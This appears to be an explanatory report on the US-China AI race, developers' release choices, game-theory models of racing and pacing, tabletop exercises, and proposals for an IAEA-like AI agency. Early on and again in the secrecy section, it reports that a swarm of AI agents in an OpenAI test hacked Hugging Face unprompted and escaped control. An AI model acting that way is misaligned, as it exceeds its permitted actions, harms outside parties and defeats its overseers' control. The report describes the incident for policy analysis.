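# The US-China AI race, the release of AI capabilities, and proposals for an international AI agency

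## The AI race and the idea of an agency like the IAEA

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Companies compete for customers and investors, while the United States and China compete because their governments see AI as a source of wealth and military strength. The main competitors are frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet built. A model is the trained program inside a product such as the chatbot ChatGPT.

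Many researchers and officials worry about an AI race, in which developers build more advanced AI as fast as possible for fear that a rival will build it first. Racing leaves less time to find out what a new model can do and to guard against harm. The harm might come from misuse, such as criminals using a model to carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

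An incident in the summer of 2026 made loss of control over AI a mainstream political issue. During a test run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The attack injured no one and did little economic damage, but Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, judged that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, proposes pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for "responsible pacing" the same month, as Aguirre (2026) noted in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Others want a permanent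 international body to manage the danger, and they often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model.

### Company against company, country against country

Anthropic cited its competitors when it loosened its own safety rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix titled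 "Commitments Related to Competitors". The head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has also suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Such an argument benefits the company that makes it by freeing it from a burdensome promise, and it does not prove that competition forced the change. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, denies being trapped by competition. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Alongside this statement, ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for pacing.

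Governments reason about each other in much the same way. In his own UN speech a day before Altman's, President Donald Trump rejected any worldwide scheme for regulating AI. He said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there, and that he was not going to "stifle growth", according to ABC News. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony" and against "forcing other countries to take sides", according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

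The race between companies is hard to separate from the race between countries. Even if all the American labs were willing to slow down together, each could still cite China as a reason not to. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for example, rejects a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government could resolve the competition among labs in its territory by imposing one speed limit on all of them, but the US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, and it also cites China as a reason for speed. A company that wants to slow down therefore depends on its competitors, then on its own government, and then on a foreign government over which neither has authority. This dependence is the main argument for international action. Amodei wants the US government to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping advanced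 chips out of Chinese hands.

Critics doubt that the two halves of that policy are compatible. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from around mid-2025, describes the arms race as a self-fulfilling prophecy in which each side hurries because it fears what the other would do with a lead. It argues that American attempts to hold China back block safety rules that can work only if both countries cooperate. The essay also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

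### The companies and the public bodies

Few American companies are in the race. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary from late November, Gul (2026) lists three that began as AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI) and several technology giants that also build models, including Google, Meta, Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main competitors for first place.

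China has dozens of developers. The best known abroad are Moonshot AI; DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund; and Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax maintain their own families of models. So does Meituan, a food-delivery company, which in June 2026 released a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul considers the large number of developers a strength, because China stays in the race even if one or two companies fail. It also complicates any agreement. A pact between companies would need only three signatures to cover most frontier AI development in the US, but a great many more to cover China's, unless the Chinese state bound all its developers.

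American labs aim for general intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Chinese developers, according to Gul, care more about practical uses and spreading the technology through the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. The United States leads in overall capability, and Dan Wang estimates the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

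Several parts of the US government handle AI policy. The Commerce Department administers export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) observes that the order rules out any compulsory licence and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, which leaves its connection with CAISI's testing unclear. In September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open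 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the six as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

In China, the foreign ministry, the economic planning commission, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, share the work on AI. China also wants a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. By July 2026, 29 countries had signed its founding agreement. The UN has a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, at which all 193 member states met for the first time that month. The panel supplies evidence, the Dialogue is a forum, and Chinese officials describe their organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, but none of the three is an inspectorate.

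### What a developer can do with a new capability

Take a lab that has just trained a model with an unusual talent for finding flaws in software. It has, roughly, four choices.

A lab can keep a model internal, for some weeks or permanently, which denies the capability to both criminals and competitors. But the lab can still use the model to help build its successor, and Amodei names AI's growing ability to do such work as the main reason progress sped up in 2026. A lab that withholds a model may therefore be racing as hard as ever. An essay in the Cairo Review raises the concern that closed development will leave other governments less able to tell how close the leading companies are to their goal.

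Restricted access means giving a model only to approved users. The usual example is organisations that defend computer networks, since they can repair flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos in 2026.

The lab can also sell the model to the public with model safeguards, which are protections built into an AI product. The model refuses certain requests, filters catch others, and staff watch for suspicious accounts. Customers use the model over the internet while it stays on computers the lab controls, so the lab can tighten the safeguards later or switch the model off. American labs sell most of their models this way, and the income helps pay for the next ones.

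A developer can instead publish a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and alter it. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a skilled user can remove the model's safeguards. But publishing the weights can quickly win the developer users around the world, and it gives countries without frontier labs a technology that no foreign company can turn off. Many Chinese developers have published open-weight models, which are often called "open source", and Fu urged other countries to promote them.

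Developers also combine these choices. They may sell a model but block its most dangerous capabilities, or start with a few approved users and add more later. Governments can also decide who gets access. Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7* reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration shut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, on security grounds.

Whether a developer releases a model depends partly on how easily others can catch up. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it copies some of the other's abilities. A competitor can do this with ordinary access, by sending the model a very large number of questions and training on the answers. Selling a model therefore carries some risk of helping a rival, which a lab avoids by keeping the model to itself.

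Export controls are government rules on which chips, machines or models companies may supply to foreigners. The United States introduced sweeping controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022 to slow China's progress. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) lists these controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs in November 2026.

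Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. More compute generally produces a more capable model, although better methods can reach the same result with less. Training requires chips, which governments can count and refuse to sell. Ownership of these chips is very uneven. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

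### Why people reach for the IAEA

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection is called safeguards, a term unrelated to the safeguards on AI models. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons must accept these inspections. The IAEA appeals to people who worry about AI because most states let it inspect a dangerous technology with valuable civilian uses, even though many of them distrust one another.

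Altman told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need "something like the IAEA" for AI, and that such a body should be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to NDTV. At the Security Council in September, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that countries must now regulate AI "just as with the atom back then". *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) also uses infectious disease as a precedent. One obstacle is that AI models are files, which are much easier to copy than enriched uranium. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, is among those who doubt the idea. He thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

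### Two questions and several kinds of evidence

Rivalry could push developers either to release dangerous capabilities or to withhold them. Releasing first brings in customers and revenue, but withholding a model lets a lab keep its best tool for its own research and prevents competitors from distilling it. The lab's government may also prefer that it withhold the model.

Whether an international body could change those incentives depends on what drives the race. Inspectors who could vouch for both sides might reduce the pressure to race if each side is hurrying mainly because it fears the other. Such reassurance would do much less if each side expects to win something enormous.

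Researchers cannot observe how AI would have developed over the past few years without China, or with an inspectorate in place from the start, so they have to combine several kinds of evidence. Mathematical models of races show which conditions would make a rational developer hurry or hold back, but not whether those conditions exist. Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI models help show whether they do, because they indicate how long a withheld capability is likely to remain exclusive. Polls record what people say they want, and simulated crises suggest how they might act under pressure, though with nothing real at stake.

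The record of actual releases is more reliable, except on motives. Gul reports that ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance in 2026 after film studios threatened to sue. Someone who looked only at the dates might have attributed the delay to caution or strategy.

On the second question, company pledges and diplomatic texts show what the parties will agree to on paper, but not what they will do under strain. The history of the IAEA is the closest thing to a full trial of the idea, but it is a single case involving a very different technology. Research on verification, meaning ways to check by inspection or technical means that a party is keeping an agreement, can establish whether inspectors would be able to detect cheating. Whether Washington and Beijing would let them in is a political matter. Detailed designs for a new agency are arguments rather than results,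 and are useful mainly because they have to specify who would inspect what and what would happen to a state that refused.

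## What game models say about racing, slowing down and secrecy

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game model of an AI race specifies the competitors, their options and a number for how much each would value every outcome. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own. Because an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, economists and philosophers have used such models to ask why developers who fear a disaster might still race towards it, and what would let them stop.

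### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Many later models build on it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

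A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its less careful AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore leaves the leader alone as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader gains nothing by going below this limit, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is at least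 as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is halved to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Doubling the lead instead would have the same effect.

The formula seems to support the argument that a national lead improves safety, but only if the laggard gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race over time in which a highly hostile laggard may gamble on a risky technology instead of giving up. In this model, a larger gap between the competitors raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

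When teams know each other's capabilities, each extra team also makes a disaster more likely, because the two front-runners are more likely to be close in capability. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar result with a different model. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people in most or all intellectual work. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed. They also found a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

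### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), they know only their own, or they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities fall at random within a range:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 1 |
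|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. Cutting corners might win it the race, but might equally ruin a win it would have had anyway, so in these two cases neither team does it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both teams know everything, the winner is dangerous if the two are close. If capabilities vary widely, the teams are more often close than both weak, so open information is more dangerous than private information. With lower enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, open information is safer.

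The higher score always wins in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their model has a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. At 0 the race is a coin toss, and as decisiveness grows without limit the results match those of the earlier model. At a decisiveness of 6, a state whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time.

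Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners to get ahead if they discover they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. Publishing progress would therefore do the most harm if a few months' lead in AI would decide everything.

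They illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check, believed it was far behind and built quickly. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Secrecy made that race worse, but openness sped up another. The very public launch of the satellite Sputnik led President Eisenhower to prioritise an American satellite programme he had neglected. These cases illustrate the model's mechanisms but do not test it, because nobody has an independent measure of how decisive those races were.

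### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who say that no country can risk slowing down often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model of this kind for RAND, an American research organisation, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them builds AGI. If the value of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

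Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other won't. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. These assumptions make racing attractive, but they argue that, under the same assumptions, a race makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely and endangers liberal democracy, so a state bent on survival should prefer mutual restraint.

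*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that contains both games. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses and still reaches superintelligence first does so safely, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. The model has four variables. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. Technological uncertainty makes the winner harder to predict from the gap. C is the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

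For two equally capable states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the model's formula gives a prisoner's dilemma if losing control is exactly as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1). Each cell shows A's payoff, then B's.

| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.57 by racing and 0.50 by pausing. If B races, A gets 0.28 by racing and 0.06 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 0.28 each, when they could have had 0.50 each if both had paused.

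If losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good, the same formula gives a trust dilemma:

| C = 4 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.31, 0.20 |
| A races | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.18, −0.18 |

A now does best by matching B, whether B pauses or races. The game has two equilibria, one where both states pause and one where both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. For equal states, one game changes to the other when the cost is about 1.6. When the cost is above about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

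Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, a race is the only equilibrium. The second table shows Trust. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because they fear a race more than they fear losing it. Subversion requires one state to be ahead of the other. With a lead of 0.2 and a cost between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because the frontrunner's pause gives it a chance.

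The 15% risk is an assumption based on opinion surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It affects the result a good deal. If the risk were 5%, two equal states would be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the harm from losing control is 2, because the border would move from 1.6 to 2.9. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, but they concede that the room for one "currently appears limited".

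The two camps therefore disagree more about the payoffs than about the logic. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lets readers set the probability of doom with a slider and see the effect. Reassurance from an international agency's inspectors may be enough in a trust dilemma, but an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma would also need penalties.

### Racing and pacing over time

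Each of those games consists of a single choice, whereas real labs watch one another for years and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled an ongoing contest in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, written after Amodei's call for pacing. They asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

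Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms share a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the more advanced firm gets further above the threshold. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger remains until the threshold catches up with the more advanced firm's capability.

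At full speed, a firm's own progress increases its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may race on to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed g, or pause if they are slightly above it. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth during a long pause while the danger continued.

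Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace together, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) with no risk. With a discount rate r (the rate at which a firm marks down future money), that is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If they race together, profit grows faster, at α − β, until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh express the risk as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give the race the same value. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard). Comparing the two, pacing pays at least as well as joint racing when

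effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year, which means a nearly 10% chance of disaster in each year of racing. If the discount rate is 0.3, pacing is worth five years of current profit. Racing is worth the same if the effective hazard is 0.1, but it is worth 3.3 years of profit if the hazard is 0.2 and 6.7 years if it is 0.05.

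Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same effective hazard at which it becomes better than racing, 0.1 a year in this example. Below that, either firm would gain by breaking away, so permanent pacing cannot last. Racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 a year here. Between 0.1 and 0.25, the firms could therefore settle into racing even though pacing would be better for them.

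The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Either way it gives up some of its own growth, but if the rival slows down too, the rival's progress hurts it less, which makup for part of the loss. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that tries pacing until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

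When the annual hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, the firms are in something like a trust dilemma. Both would rather pace but may race anyway, and an outsider who coordinated them could make them better off. Below 0.1, an outsider would have to overrule them. Even hazards in this lower range are worrying, because the firms count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. They would race at a hazard of 0.09, even though a 9% annual chance of catastrophe would appal most people.

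Faster safety research can make the firms pace in response to milder dangers. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.1 to 0.04 and the other from 0.25 to 0.1. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

Firms can also sustain pacing if each keeps to the pace until the other breaks away, and then races forever. This threat works only if each firm notices when the other breaks away.

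### What changes when capabilities are hidden

A lab can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside learns what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Until a capability is deployed, it produces no profit or risk, and the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival responds, building a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. The rival never closes this gap because it can only match the firm's full speed, not exceed it.

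This becomes more tempting as the lag grows. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.12 a year, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is no longer than about eight months. The limit rises to about 1.8 years at a hazard of 0.15 and to 4.6 years at 0.2. Below 0.1 pacing cannot be sustained at any lag, and from 0.25 upwards it can be sustained at any lag. These figures show how the model behaves and are not estimates for real companies.

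Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest using an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's, and name the nonprofit METR as an example. But they assume that a model is harmless until its release, which is doubtful because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped control during a test. If internal models are dangerous too, a long lag before release hides risk as well as progress.

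This result is in tension with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know least, but the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In the older model, each team chooses once and cannot react, so it can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge whether cutting corners would be worthwhile. In the newer one, firms can observe and respond to what their rivals do, and the prospect of a response deters them from cheating. An inspectorate might be able to provide only the useful kind of knowledge, by confirming that each side is keeping to the agreed pace without publishing who is ahead or by how much. That would be difficult if the pace itself depended on measured capabilities.

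Better monitoring does not always help, even when firms can react. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) considered firms that can stop but never restart. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops first falls behind for a long time before its rival follows. They then supposed that each firm suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that will never stop. Two rational firms might agree to stop on the same date, but faster monitoring tempts each to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

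In one example, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational. The firms can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.6 units, restraint becomes possible again, because a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow almost at once. So at middling levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm, even though a large improvement would help.

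### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Threatening to race in response does not deter a rival that is happy to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Fudenberg and Koh summarise it, the United States and China could sustain cooperation on AI if each faced the prospect of the other sabotaging or destroying its data centres. The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In terms of the models above, the threat lowers the payoff from breaking away, so it might restrain states in a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance would fail.

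An attack on a nuclear power's data centres would be worth the risk only if superintelligence could be expected to bring something close to lasting dominance. According to Roussel and colleagues, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) have challenged the idea that winning the race brings a decisive advantage. But if states do believe in a decisive advantage, Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that they also have a reason to go to war over it, and that a threat of sabotage could start the great-power conflict it is meant to prevent.

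Sabotage is also harder to time than nuclear retaliation, because it has to come before the rival finishes, whereas retaliation answers an attack that nobody could miss. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a strong state gets only unreliable signals about a weaker state's arms programme. In that model, the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. A government that relied on sabotage would have to judge how close its rival was from evidence that the rival had every reason to hide. If it misjudged, it could start a war over a system that was years away or act too late for its threat to work. Destroying a data centre would also leave intact any copies of a model stored elsewhere.

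Rewards can achieve some of what threats do. *The IAEA Solution*, another model published by GovAI, describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside enforcer as long as each side values what it receives more than what it gives up. As the paper's title suggests, this resembles the central bargain of the nuclear system, in which states forgo weapons and get help with civilian technology.

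### What the models assume

Most of these models have two players, each with a single will. A two-player model fits the United States and China better than it fits China's dozens of developers. It also leaves out domestic politics, such as a disagreement between a minister who wants a treaty and a general who does not. Roussel and colleagues note that an American government facing an election every four years may make decisions against the country's long-term interest.

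Several models also end the game when somebody wins. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will build AGI, but the country that came second might still build its own, with its own risk of losing control. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety, because each side relies on the other's care. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) replaces the single contest with a series of interactions between the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh let the firms interact indefinitely, but safety research in their model advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A lab that could use its profits to speed up safety research would face a different choice.

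None of the game models lets a developer choose whether to sell an AI model, restrict access to it, publish its weights or keep it internal. The players choose how fast to go or how careful to be, and the modeller decides what their rivals can see. Even the lag in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is a fixed number that the firms cannot change. The game models can therefore show how secrecy affects restraint, but not whether competition makes labs more secretive. They also leave out distillation, which gives a leading developer a reason to withhold its best work.

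Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the danger of racing, and small changes in any of them can turn one game into another. When a model has two equilibria, it does not predict which one the players will reach, because that depends on what they believe about each other and about the danger. Roussel and colleagues similarly argue that governments act on how harmful they think losing control would be, even if they are wrong. They read opinion polls, expert statements and the new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm has been rising since 2023.

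## What polls and simulated crises show

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments act on how dangerous they believe AI to be. If so, those beliefs help determine whether a race looks like a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Researchers have studied these beliefs by polling the public and AI researchers, and by running tabletop exercises in which people play governments or companies in an imagined crisis.

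### Playing the race

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a loose scenario exercise and was given fixed rules a year later. There are usually four teams, which represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

Facilitators ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent party then asked the three lead facilitators what they had learned. They recalled teams making international agreements that were hard to keep robust, and sudden crises that changed the course of a game. The facilitators had watched many games, but their impressions are not a reliable measure of how often teams raced, hid what they had built or reached agreements.

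TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told them that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. Because the moderator decided what followed from the ban, a simulation like this is better evidence of how people choose under pressure than of how China would respond.

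### Two moonshots and other crises

RAND runs shorter exercises, many of them with serving officials. RAND says each one simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the players discuss options and recommend a course to the president. In the first year or so, RAND held 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the project. These sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players a session. RAND has now run hundreds of sessions, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

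*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to the AI race. In six sessions, players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and that the company wanted direct government support.

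The players disagreed about whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Anyone who thought that the first owner of AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players with the same facts gave different advice when they judged the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control differently, and these are the same two variables found in the game models. The report's key takeaways do not include how many players held each view, so they do not show which camp was larger.

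Players often supported investment in AI and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give labs access to secret government data. These measures would speed up American AI, whatever the country later decided about China. The players also struggled to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were credible, and they wanted the government to be able to check quickly. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six sessions.

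Every participant played an American, and China appeared only in the briefing papers. The sessions can therefore suggest how officials might argue in Washington, but not whether Beijing would accept an entente.

Other RAND scenarios concern accidents and misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants, including senior officials, faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four sessions in which players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis.

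Governments outside the US-China contest have less to bargain with. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. A rival open-weight model then removed the officials' leverage, because no company can recall copies of such a model.

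Players in all these exercises face no real consequences, whether they recommend a risky confrontation or trusting China. This could make them bolder or more trusting than they would be in a real crisis, so it is hard to know which way it biases the results. Girven describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness".

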